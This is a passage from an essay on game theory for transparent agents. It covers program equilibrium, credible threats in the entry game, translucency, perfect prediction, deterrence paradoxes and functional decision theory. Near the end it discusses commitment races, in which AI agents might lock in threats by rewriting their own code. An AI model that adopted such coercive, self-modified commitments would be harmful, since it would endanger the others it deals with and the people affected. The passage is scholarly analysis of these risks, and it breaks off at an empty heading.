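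The formalisation settles the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own limit, that a search for a proof has failed.

Duclaux and colleagues also computed the equilibria of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player chooses from eight programs. Some equilibria always lead to cooperation and others always lead to defection. In one other equilibrium, the players randomise and both cooperate with probability 11/18. Transparency therefore made cooperation possible but did not rule out defection. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, and every population ended in full cooperation. Such a process can favour one equilibrium when subgame perfection allows them all, though the result may depend on which programs are available.

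### Applying the test to whoever chooses the programs

A defender of subgame perfection can still include the choice of programs in the game tree and apply the test there. If the players choose their programs one after another, the game has proper subgames again.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, take this approach to smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that anyone can read and their creators can no longer control. They add an earlier node for each player who can commit, with one branch for every strategy that player could lock in, and then look for the subgame-perfect equilibria of the larger tree.

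In one example, player 2 chooses whether to give player 1 a coin, and player 1 then chooses whether to trigger nuclear annihilation. Annihilation would be equally disastrous for both players, so without commitments the threat is empty and player 2 keeps the coin. If player 1 can first lock in a program that triggers annihilation unless player 1 receives the coin, player 2 hands it over. This outcome is subgame perfect in the larger game tree that includes the commitment move.

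The subgame-perfect outcome of the entry game depends on which player commits first. If the incumbent publishes its program first, it chooses Fight, the entrant stays out, and the incumbent gets 2. If the entrant publishes first, it chooses Enter, the incumbent shares, and both get 1.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves its subgame-perfect payoffs unchanged. The entry game is not resilient, since the incumbent's commitment changes the payoffs from (1, 1) to (0, 2). They also compare two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, the seller can publish a program that forces the buyer to dispute delivery of an item that arrived, and so to lose a deposit. The other scheme is resilient.

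Subgame perfection can still apply to the larger game in which players choose programs, but there it tests whether the incumbent was right to choose its program. Selten's test was supposed to let the entrant predict from the payoffs alone whether the incumbent would fight. In the larger game, the entrant finds this out by reading the program, so the incumbent's payoffs after entry no longer matter to the prediction.

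The larger tree must also specify the order in which the players commit, which the original game does not determine. If they commit simultaneously, the test again excludes nothing. To illustrate the advantage of committing first, Landis and Schwartzbach use the letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders whether to retaliate after a nuclear strike. An order to retaliate is meant to deter an enemy. But suppose the enemy will know what the letter says and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister must then either provoke an attack or leave the country without a deterrent.

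Backward induction from the choice of programs also requires the designers to know how each possible pair of programs would behave. Critch and colleagues doubt that designers can always work this out, and consider it unrealistic to model them as in equilibrium if they cannot predict the result of even one game. They therefore want to study how programs interact whether or not anyone chose them optimally.

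Finally, the program's output has to determine what happens. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* describes two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Even if each has read the other's code, neither can be sure the other will press the button its program selects. If the incumbent's owner can override the program after entry, the original test applies again and the threat to fight fails it.

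## Solution concepts built for transparent players

In a program equilibrium, each player still assumes that changing her own program would leave the others' programs unchanged. Two families of solution concepts drop this assumption. In the first, a player may believe that if she changed her plan, the others would notice and change theirs. In the second, each player assumes that the others foresee whatever she chooses.

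### Translucent players

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) begins with two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain *r*, and being sued costs a larger amount *p*, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose a firm expects the other not to sue, but thinks that a decision to sue would leak with probability *ε* and that the other firm would then sue too. Its expected payoff from suing is *r* − *εp*. With *r* = 1, *p* = 20 and *ε* = 0.1, this is −1, so the firm does better by not suing, which gives it 0.

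Halpern and Pass keep the original game and describe only what each player believes would happen if she switched. They do this because they see several difficulties with adding the leaks to the game tree, which a defender of subgame perfection might suggest. The modeller would have to specify how likely each leak is, how players respond to it, how they respond if that response leaks, and so on without end. It is also unclear what a player "intends" to do if she may change her mind after a leak.

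Their model uses a selection function like Halpern's earlier one. Given a state, a player and a strategy, it picks the closest state in which that player uses that strategy. Earlier models of this kind kept the other players' strategies the same in that state, but here they may differ. Player *i* is rational in using strategy *s* if, for every alternative *t*,

expected payoff of *s* against what the others are doing ≥ expected payoff of *t* against what they would do if *i* switched to *t*.

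A player counterfactually believes a statement if she is certain that it is true and would remain true if she switched to any other strategy. Common counterfactual belief of rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone counterfactually believes that everyone else is rational, everyone counterfactually believes that everyone else holds this belief, and so on. A player does not have to believe that she would still be rational after switching, since that could be true only if all her strategies were rational.

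### Which plans survive

Halpern and Pass prove that a deletion procedure finds all the strategies compatible with this condition. One strategy minimax dominates another if its worst payoff is higher than the other's best payoff. The procedure deletes every minimax dominated strategy, recalculates the best and worst payoffs using only the strategies that remain, and repeats until no dominated strategies are left. The order of deletion does not affect the result.

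A player can justify any strategy that is not minimax dominated. She can believe that the others are now doing what suits her best and would do whatever hurt her most if she switched. No belief could justify a dominated strategy, because switching to the strategy that dominates it would leave her better off even if the others responded in the worst way for her.

In the prisoner's dilemma with Howard's payoffs, cooperation survives because its best payoff, 2, exceeds defection's worst payoff, 1. Defection also survives, since it can bring 3. If a player expects the other to cooperate, but to detect a defection and defect in response with probability *ε*, defecting has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *ε*) + *ε* = 3 − 2*ε*. Cooperating is then at least as good if *ε* is at least one half. But if the players believe that nobody would respond to a switch, the condition allows only defection, as in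 standard theory.

Halpern and Pass prove that if the players also know one another's actual strategies, each must get at least what she could guarantee herself against the surviving strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, this allows mutual cooperation and mutual defection but rules out one player exploiting the other.

Another of their examples shows how the theory differs from program equilibrium. Two players each announce a whole number from 1 to *k*. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever announces the larger one gets an extra 0.5. When *k* = 3, announcing 1 gives a payoff of exactly 1, while any other number gives at least 1.5, so the procedure deletes 1. Announcing 2 now gives 2, while announcing 3 gives at least 2.5, so the procedure also deletes 2 and both players announce 3.

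A program equilibrium could instead have both players announce 2, with each program threatening to announce 1 if the other program is different. The deviator would then get at most 1.5, but the punisher would get only 1, less than from any other announcement. Common counterfactual belief of rationality excludes this threat because it allows players to punish only with strategies that are rational for the punisher. Such threats are allowed if the players have only ordinary common belief in rationality.

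This resembles Selten's requirement that threats be credible, but is weaker. In the entry game, planning to fight gives the incumbent 2 at best, and planning to share gives it 1 at worst, so the plan to fight survives. Planning to fight is rational if the incumbent believes that the entrant would detect a plan to share and would then enter. The procedure assesses the whole plan, so the payoff lost by fighting after an actual entry does not count against a plan that keeps the entrant out.

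The theory even lets the entrant stay out when it knows that the incumbent plans to share. The entrant only has to believe that the incumbent would switch to a plan to fight if the entrant decided to enter. That switch would be rational for an incumbent that wrongly expected the entrant to stay out, and the theory allows that mistake. In the market, however, the incumbent would see the entry before responding. Translucency is therefore a reasonable model of intentions that leak before anyone moves, but it does not test what a player would do after seeing an unexpected move.

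It is similarly permissive in the three-move centipede game, where it rules out no plans. If the players know each other's strategies, it rules out only the outcome in which player 1 goes in and player 2 stops, because player 1 gets 1 and could have had 2 by staying out.

### Perfect prediction

In 2000, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed the more radical assumption that the players know in advance how the game will end, and that if any of them had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen that choice instead. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) turns this assumption into a procedure for solving finite games of perfect information without chance moves, in which no player is indifferent between two endings.

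The procedure looks for an ending that players would still bring about if they all knew it was coming. It starts at the first node and applies two principles:

- **Preemption.** If the player who moves could guarantee more than some outcome gives them by taking a different branch, that outcome cannot be the known ending, so the procedure deletes it. The guarantee takes account only of outcomes that are still possible.
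- **Rational choice.** If every remaining outcome in one branch is better for the player than every remaining outcome in the others, the player takes that branch. The procedure deletes the others and moves to the next node.

There is also a shortcut that works through the game one node at a time. At each node, it keeps the branch that contains the player's highest remaining payoff and deletes the others. It also deletes any outcome in the kept branch that gives the player less than their highest payoff in the deleted branches.

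In the three-move centipede game, the payoffs to players 1 and 2 are (2, 0) if player 1 stops at the first move, (1, 3) if player 2 stops at the second, (4, 2) if player 1 stops at the third, and (3, 5) if neither stops.

1. Suppose everyone knew that the game would end with player 2 stopping. Player 1 would get 1, and so would stay out and get 2. The game would then not end that way, so the procedure deletes (1, 3).
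2. Going in can now lead only to 4 or 3 for player 1. Both are better than 2, so player 1 goes in, and the procedure deletes (2, 0).
3. At the middle node, stopping is no longer possible, so player 2 continues.
4. At the last node, player 1 stops to get 4 rather than 3.

Under perfect prediction, the game ends at (4, 2), which is better for both players than the (2, 0) they get under backward induction. Backward induction gives the same choice at the last node, but player 2 would stop at the middle node, so player 1 stays out.

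Player 2 continues even though stopping would give them 3 rather than 2. On this theory, player 2 reasons that if they were going to stop, player 1 would have foreseen it and stayed out, so play would never have reached the middle node. Dupuy derives a maxim from this: never do something that you would have had no opportunity to do if others had anticipated it.

The same reasoning can support trust. In what Fourny and colleagues call the assurance game, Peter can end the game with 0 for both players or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives both of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. Under backward induction, she would cheat, so he ends the game. Under perfect prediction, he would have foreseen the cheating and ended the game, so she cannot cheat after he trusts her. He therefore trusts her and she cooperates, although they play only once and have no contract.

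### What the procedure guarantees

Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium. At each node, nothing can delete the outcome the moving player likes best, so at least one outcome remains. Outcomes also cannot remain in two different branches, because the player's worst remaining outcome would then be worse than everything left in some other branch, and preemption would delete it.

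The equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome is better for both players. Suppose one were. The procedure must have deleted it because a player could guarantee more than it gives them. But the equilibrium gives that player even less, so the procedure would have deleted the equilibrium too.

A Pareto-optimal outcome can still leave one player worse off than backward induction would. Fourny and colleagues compare perfect prediction with backward induction in every game where one player either ends the game or lets the other choose between two endings. There are 18 such games if they are distinguished only by how each player ranks the three endings. The two methods agree in 15. Perfect prediction is better for both players in one of the others, the assurance game, and worse for the player who moves second in the remaining two.

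One of those two is an entry game with a vengeful incumbent. Suppose the incumbent gets 1.5 from fighting entry and 1 from sharing, while the other payoffs stay the same. The threat to fight is now credible in Selten's sense, so by backward induction the entrant stays out. Perfect prediction, however, deletes the outcome in which the incumbent fights, because an entrant who foresaw it would have stayed out. Only sharing is then possible after entry, so the entrant enters.

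| Game | Backward induction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Three-move centipede | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |
| Assurance game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Entry game | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Entry game with a vengeful incumbent | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the ordinary entry game, both methods rule out the fight, backward induction because it is bad for the incumbent and perfect prediction because it is bad for the entrant. Perfect prediction therefore also rules out threats that pass the standard credibility test.

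### Avoiding the paradox

Perfect prediction avoids the backward induction paradox because it works forward from the first node and applies its principles only at nodes already shown to be on the path of play. It evaluates alternative moves only by what they would guarantee. Players never have to explain an impossible move, so they need no policy for revising their beliefs.

The procedure uses staying out to rule out (1, 3) and then rules out staying out too. Fourny and colleagues defend this as an ordinary proof by contradiction, though it may look like the same mistake. The assumption that the game ends at (1, 3) implies that player 1 stays out, but because the assumption is false, player 1 need not stay out. The argument also concerns a choice at the first node, which play certainly reaches, whereas backward induction in this game relies on a choice at a node that its solution makes unreachable.

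A perfect prediction equilibrium specifies a path through the game tree, but not what players would do off that path. Fourny and colleagues say that it therefore makes no sense to ask for an equilibrium in each subgame, so subgame perfection does not apply to their theory. The theory also doesn't cover how a player should respond to a move it had ruled out. An AI agent whose opponent deviates because of an execution error would need another theory to decide what to do next.

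### When players move simultaneously

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, applies the same idea to games where players choose at the same time, again without randomising and without ties. The resulting solution concept, the perfectly transparent equilibrium, assumes that players are rational, and correctly predict one another's strategies, in all possible worlds, including those where somebody chooses differently.

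The procedure deletes outcomes rather than strategies. Let *S*₀ contain every outcome, meaning every combination of strategies. At each round, an outcome stays in *S*ₖ only if every player *i* gets at least

max over *t* of min *u*ᵢ,

where *t* ranges over the strategies of player *i* that appear in *S*ₖ₋₁, and the minimum is player *i*'s lowest payoff among the outcomes in *S*ₖ₋₁ that include *t*. If one outcome survives every round, it is the equilibrium.

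In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, so the first round deletes the two outcomes in which a lone cooperator gets 0. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Cooperating now guarantees 2 while defecting brings 1, so the second round deletes mutual defection. Translucency allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but perfect transparency allows only mutual cooperation.

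Other games have no perfectly transparent equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose X or Y, with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses X** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 chooses Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

The first round deletes (1, 1), because each player can guarantee 2. Player 1 can then guarantee 3 by choosing Y, and player 2 can guarantee 3 by choosing X, so the second round deletes (2, 2). With only (4, 3) and (3, 4) left, player 1 can guarantee 4 by choosing X, and player 2 can guarantee 4 by choosing Y. No outcome gives both players 4, so the third round deletes everything. The players want to coordinate but disagree about how, and perfect foresight does not settle the disagreement. If they moved in turn, perfect prediction and backward induction would both select the first mover's preferred outcome.

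Fourny proves that a perfectly transparent equilibrium, when one exists, is unique and Pareto-optimal. In symmetric games it coincides with what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality in 1983. Hofstadter argued that if reason alone determines the answer, all rational players in a symmetric game must choose the same strategy, so they should choose the one that is best when everybody uses it. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) links this idea to translucent players, since Halpern and Pass's condition also allows the superrational outcome. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) extends the equilibrium to games that combine successive and hidden moves, where it is also unique and Pareto-optimal if it exists.

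These assumptions are much stronger than Halpern and Pass's. Their translucent players need not think they would still be rational after switching, whereas here everyone would be rational after any possible switch. Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, calls the assumption that players know all the relevant facts "outrageously unrealistic" and finds that it limits their powers of deduction in other possible worlds. With each deviation from the actual world, the players have completed one fewer round of deletion, until they regard everything as possible. Fourny conjectures that players cannot simultaneously know all the facts, draw every logical conclusion and be rational in all possible worlds. An agent that proves things about its own move runs into a similar limit.

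### Does it matter that somebody foresaw the choice?

Perfect prediction depends on player 2's reason for continuing at the middle node of the centipede. A critic can object that player 2 can no longer change player 1's earlier decision to continue, and gets 3 by stopping rather than 2 by continuing.

Fourny discusses this objection using Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor that has always been right so far put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

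Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause. The predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice cannot affect what is in the box. If the million is there with probability *q*, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so taking both is better whatever *q* is. According to Fourny, Stalnaker argued along these lines in 1972 that taking one box would not change the probability that the prediction is "one box". Nash equilibrium makes the same assumption when it holds the other players' strategies fixed.

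Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the agent should take one box. Fourny recommends the same choice but rejects this reason for it. He holds that the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice, meaning that if the agent had chosen otherwise, the predictor would have predicted otherwise. Taking one box would then bring $1,000,000 and taking both would bring $1,000. On this view, the choice is more than evidence about the prediction, though it does not cause it. Fourny considers the problem underspecified because it leaves open whether the prediction would still have been right if the agent had chosen differently.

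Fourny follows Dupuy in citing entangled particles as evidence that such dependence is possible without causation. If the measurement on one particle had come out differently, the measurement on the other would have too, although neither result causes the other. The example may show that events can depend on each other in this way, but it does not show that a free choice can be one of them, because nobody chooses the result of a measurement.

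Fourny's other argument is more convincing for AI agents. An agent may be unable to tell whether it is making the real decision or is a simulation run by the predictor. Suppose player 1 went in only after running a copy of player 2's program and seeing it continue. The copy's choice then caused player 1's move. If player 2 cannot tell whether it is the copy, and would care about the real payoffs if it were, then even causal decision theory gives it a reason to continue. The dependence between the prediction and the move also has an ordinary explanation, since the same program produced both. In a causal model, reasoning under perfect prediction means considering a change to the program's output wherever it runs, not just to one move.

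This defence requires player 1 to have run or analysed the program. Fourny and colleagues claim that perfect prediction need not be real, as long as all the players believe in it. That shared belief is enough to reach the equilibrium, but this doesn't make it reasonable. If player 1 had no insight into player 2, player 2 gives up 1 for nothing by continuing. If only player 1 believes in perfect prediction, player 1 goes in, player 2 stops, and player 1 gets 1 instead of 2.

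Even if choices and predictions do depend on each other in this way, that does not fully justify the perfect prediction equilibrium. In the centipede, player 2 has a selfish reason to be the kind of player who continues, because otherwise player 1 would have stayed out and player 2 would have got 0 instead of 2. By the same reasoning, the incumbent in the entry game should be the kind of player who fights, because the entrant would have foreseen the fight and stayed out, and the incumbent would have got 2 instead of the 1 it gets from sharing. Perfect prediction excludes fighting anyway, because if the entrant had foreseen a fight, the incumbent would never have had the chance to fight. The theory rules out any choice that would have prevented the situation in which the player makes it, even when the player would have preferred to prevent that situation.

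## Should an agent carry out a threat that has failed?

Suppose an incumbent plans to fight any entry, but the entrant enters anyway. The incumbent would now get 1 by sharing and −1 by fighting. Under subgame perfection, the incumbent should share, because only what can still happen counts, and it no longer matters that the plan might have kept the entrant out.

This is an assumption about rationality, and there are alternatives. One is to judge whole plans, and count a move as rational if it belongs to the plan that was best to adopt. On this view, an incumbent with good reason to adopt a plan that includes fighting would also have good reason to fight. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, usually with nuclear deterrence as the example.

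### Kavka's paradox

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It is confident that the threat will work if it really intends to retaliate, but it fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would punish the leaders responsible and keep them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might destroy the human race. Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation, and defines it by four conditions:

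- The agent probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- The intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- The threatened harm is very large, but not much larger than the harm from the offence.
- If the offence occurred, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka argues that it is right to form the intention in this situation, even though acting on it would be wrong. This contradicts the common view that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. That view is plausible because intentions usually matter only through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also affects the opponent, and if it works, the agent never has to act on it.

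A further paradox is that a rational and moral agent, whom Kavka describes as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue", cannot form the intention to retaliate. The agent knows it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate if the threat failed, so pledging to do it anyway is only trying to intend it.

Kavka thought that few real situations meet his conditions, because a bluff usually has some chance of success. Transparency removes that chance. If the entrant can read the incumbent's program, the threat deters entry only if the program contains the plan to fight. The incumbent then faces a self-interested version of Kavka's problem. The plan would raise its payoff from 1 to 2, but it can have the plan only if it would fight after entry, accepting −1 when it could get 1.

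### From rational plans to rational acts

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that retaliation can be rational. According to the summary in MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier argued that it is rational to form an intention if doing so maximises the agent's expected utility, and rational to carry out an intention if it is rational to form it. On this view the incumbent should fight, although fighting would be irrational if it had played no part in deterrence.

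Gauthier reasoned similarly about cooperation. People who keep mutually beneficial agreements in a prisoner's dilemma can make agreements that others cannot. He therefore recommended "constrained maximization", which means keeping such agreements and otherwise maximising one's own utility. The philosopher Stephen Darwall stresses that Gauthier considered this the correct theory of rational conduct, not merely a useful thing to believe.

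This argument assumes that other people can tell what an agent is disposed to do, since otherwise the agent would do better to fake the disposition. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier assumed that people are translucent rather than fully transparent, so others can judge their dispositions more accurately than chance but not with certainty.

In the entry game, we can calculate how translucent an incumbent must be to benefit from a disposition to fight. Suppose the entrant has probability *t* of recognising an incumbent that would fight, and stays out if it does but otherwise enters. An incumbent disposed to fight then expects 2*t* − (1 − *t*) = 3*t* − 1. If an incumbent disposed to share always faces entry and gets 1, the disposition to fight is better when *t* is above 2/3.

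### Why Gauthier changed his mind about threats

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends a narrower position. He imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart and who would both do better harvesting together than alone. The farmer whose crops ripen first can get help only by sincerely promising to return it, since he is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help, he gains nothing by returning it. If he judges each act by its consequences alone, he knows he won't return the help, so he cannot sincerely promise to, and he harvests alone.

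Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible. He applies this to Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that would make you miserably ill for a day. You will have been paid, or not, before the time comes to drink. Kavka thinks it would be irrational to drink, which makes it hard to form the intention. Gauthier thinks you should drink. He argues that it would be worth spending the night tied to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth, if that would convince the scholar, and that making up your mind to drink is an easier way to get the same million.

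Threats are different. Gauthier proposes that an agent with an earlier commitment should compare two expectations:

- how well its life will go if it keeps the commitment
- how well its life would have gone if it had made no such commitment

The agent should keep the commitment if doing so leaves it at least as well off as if it had never made the commitment. Otherwise it should do whatever is best now. The farmer should return the help, because harvesting together is better for him than harvesting alone. But an incumbent whose threat has failed gets −1 by fighting, and would have got 1 if it had made no threat and shared. It should therefore share, as subgame perfection also recommends. Because the incumbent knows this in advance, it cannot make the threat sincerely.

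Gauthier previously held that if a threat was rational to make, it was rational to carry out, even after it had failed. He gave this up because the agent learns from the failure that it was wrong to believe threatening was its best course. Someone who has received help in return for a promise doesn't learn that promising was a mistake, since the promise worked.

Gauthier allows an exception for policies. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating whenever competitors cut their prices. Even if retaliation is a mistake in one case, the firm should still retaliate if the policy as a whole leaves it better off than having no policy. Suppose our incumbent faces a series of entrants. Each entrant it deters raises its payoff by 2 − 1 = 1, and each fight lowers its payoff by 2, from 1 to −1. By Gauthier's test, it should fight if the policy deters more than two entrants for every one it has to fight.

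The exception does not cover what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if carried out. If a price war would bankrupt the incumbent, no earlier gains could make up for it, so a rational incumbent cannot sincerely threaten one, however unlikely the threat is to fail. Gauthier admits that making such a threat might have saved the agent from serious misfortune. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will look best from every point in time.

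### Rational irrationality

In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Gauthier had objected that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. By 1994 Gauthier agreed that a view of this kind is not formally inconsistent, but he objected that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating.

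The philosopher Derek Parfit also held that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In Parfit (2001), *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, two transparent people live on a desert island. One always carries out her threats, and hopes to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. He can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut.

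If an act is rational whenever it comes from a rational disposition, he should refuse, although he knows that she will kill them both. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his principle. Parfit himself thought that the man had good reason to acquire the disposition but that acting on it is irrational. Parfit's view seems more natural, since the disposition can no longer do the man any good and a coconut would save his life.

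An entrant that has read an incumbent's program and found it disposed to fight should stay out, whichever side of the dispute is right. The dispute does matter for an incumbent that did not change itself before entry and is still deciding whether to fight.

Lewis also asks how an agent can give itself an intention to retaliate. The agent needs a motive, such as a desire for revenge, because muttering "I shall" is not enough. But an agent with that desire would have a reason to retaliate. Lewis answers that retaliating would then be rational only in a minimal sense, since it would satisfy one desire but not serve the agent's desires as a whole.

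### Functional and updateless decision theory

In Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), *Functional Decision Theory*, the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks: "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" When it receives an input *x*, such as "the entrant has entered", it proceeds as follows:

1. For each available act *a*, it supposes that its decision function returns *a* for the input *x*.
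2. It works out its expected payoff under that supposition, including the effects on anyone who has predicted the function.
3. It chooses the act with the highest expected payoff.

Causal decision theory would instead change only the present act and hold the earlier prediction fixed.

Updateless decision theory leads to similar conclusions by choosing a whole policy *π*, which names an act for every observation the agent might make. It selects the policy that maximises

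∑ *P*(*w*) *U*(*w*, *π*).

The sum runs over all the situations *w* that the agent considered possible before observing anything. *P*(*w*) is the probability it gave to *w* at that point, and *U*(*w*, *π*) is its payoff in *w* if it follows *π*. After making an observation, the agent does what the policy prescribes and does not choose again using updated probabilities.

A standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ × (−100) + ½ × 1,000 = $450 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when it knows it will get nothing in return.

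In the entry game, let *a* be the probability that the entrant enters against a program that would fight, and *b* the probability that it enters against one that would share.

- Fighting after entry is worth 2(1 − *a*) − *a* = 2 − 3*a* as a policy.
- Sharing after entry is worth 2(1 − *b*) + *b* = 2 − *b*.

Both theories therefore recommend fighting if 3*a* is less than *b*. An entrant that reads programs perfectly and responds in its own interest has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so fighting is worth 2 and sharing 1. If the entrant misreads one fighter in ten, fighting is still worth 1.7. In both cases, the two theories recommend that the incumbent carry out the threat even when it fails, and accept a payoff of −1. By Gauthier's later test, the incumbent should use the information that the threat has failed and share. If the entrant enters no matter what, *a* = *b* = 1. Fighting is then worth −1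 and sharing 1, so both theories recommend sharing.

By the same reasoning, an entrant should resist. Suppose the incumbent can predict the entrant and responds in its own interest. If the entrant would give way to a program that fights, the incumbent will run one, and the entrant gets 0. If the entrant would enter anyway, the incumbent will share, and the entrant gets 1. The entrant should therefore enter whatever program it reads, even if the incumbent has mispredicted it and the program will certainly fight.

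### Good commitments and good choices

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to this last kind of advice. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know that nothing like this will happen to you again. Under functional decision theory, you should not pay, because a person who would refuse is less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not one of your options.

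Schwarz agrees that people who are known to refuse will face less blackmail, but he thinks this bears on which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, which is a different question from what the agent should choose. Even as advice to engineers, functional decision theory may fail, since somebody might punish agents for using it, for example. He also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, so under the theory he should have children, and he has a worse life than a causal decision theorist would.

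One commenter on Schwarz's essay replied that an agent that follows the theory never faces blackmail if predictors are infallible, so asking how it would fare if blackmailed is a mistake. Schwarz responded that his predictors are reliable but fallible. Fallible prediction is also the relevant case for a failed threat, since a threat that cannot fail never has to be carried out.

Schwarz suggests that an engineer could give the agent different desires instead. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse, and the refusal will be rational according to causal decision theory. The incumbent's designer could make the incumbent value revenge enough to prefer fighting to sharing. The threat would then pass Selten's test without any change to the theory of rational choice. Lewis discussed a similar implanted desire, but here the engineer can install it from the beginning.

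Schwarz also objects that step 1 of the procedure can require the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, as in the five-and-ten problem. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to work out what would follow from this. Schwarz wonders why the agent does not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that shares, since such agents could exist. The calculation above in effect does this, since it is based on how the entrant would treat each kind of program.

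Later forum writers have also read these theories as accounts of what it is good to have committed to. Anthony DiGiovanni makes the related point, in the 2023 post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, that a causal decision theorist who expects others to read its program can commit to a beneficial policy because the commitment will cause them to treat it better. According to DiGiovanni, competition favours agents whose visible policies influence others in this way, but not agents that follow a policy to their own detriment when nobody had a chance to observe it.

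On this reading, Selten's test still correctly assesses the incumbent's choice after entry. But the entrant cannot rely on it to predict what a well-designed incumbent will do, because the designer may have had good reason to build one that fails the test.

### Commitment races

Under functional and updateless decision theory, each firm should refuse to back down if the other will adapt, but neither theory determines which firm adapts. Suppose the incumbent thinks there is an 80% chance that the entrant would give way to a program that fights. Fighting is then worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 to the incumbent, more than the 1 it would get from sharing. Suppose the entrant thinks there is a 90% chance that the incumbent would foresee certain entry and share. Entering regardless is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the entrant, more than the 0 it would get by giving way to the incumbent's threat. The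 entrant therefore enters, the incumbent fights, and both get −1.

Each firm expected the other to respond to it, and both theories take such expectations as given, so neither firm has misapplied its theory. When programs read each other, the entry game has some equilibria in which the entrant stays out and others in which it enters and the incumbent accommodates it, and updatelessness does not select between them.

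DiGiovanni compares the situation to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An updateless agent avoids using information that would weaken its bargaining position, including information about the other agent's demands. When two such agents meet, they in effect choose simultaneously. Each has an incentive to drive straight if it expects the other to swerve, and their initial beliefs may be incompatible.

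This gives agents a reason to commit early, a problem Daniel Kokotajlo named in a 2019 forum post, *The Commitment Races problem*. He observes that agents who care only about consequences are both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the other side to yield, and they yield to credible threats themselves. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both throw theirs out before seeing the other do it, they crash.

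An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning about the other's commitments, even if the other committed earlier in time. Because an agent can learn about those commitments by working out what the other would do, it has an incentive to commit before it has thought for long, and so before it knows enough to choose a sensible commitment. Kokotajlo likens this to the centipede game, because the agents would do better collectively if they all kept learning, but each gains by stopping sooner.

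Kokotajlo answers the objection that people rarely get into such fights by arguing that an AI agent could make a lifelong commitment by altering its own code, and could make that commitment credible more easily than a person can. Threats could also be more devastating, and concern for reputation might restrain powerful agents less. He thinks the stakes are high enough to justify more work on the problem, but does not claim that disaster is the likely outcome.

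### Conditional policies and fair shares

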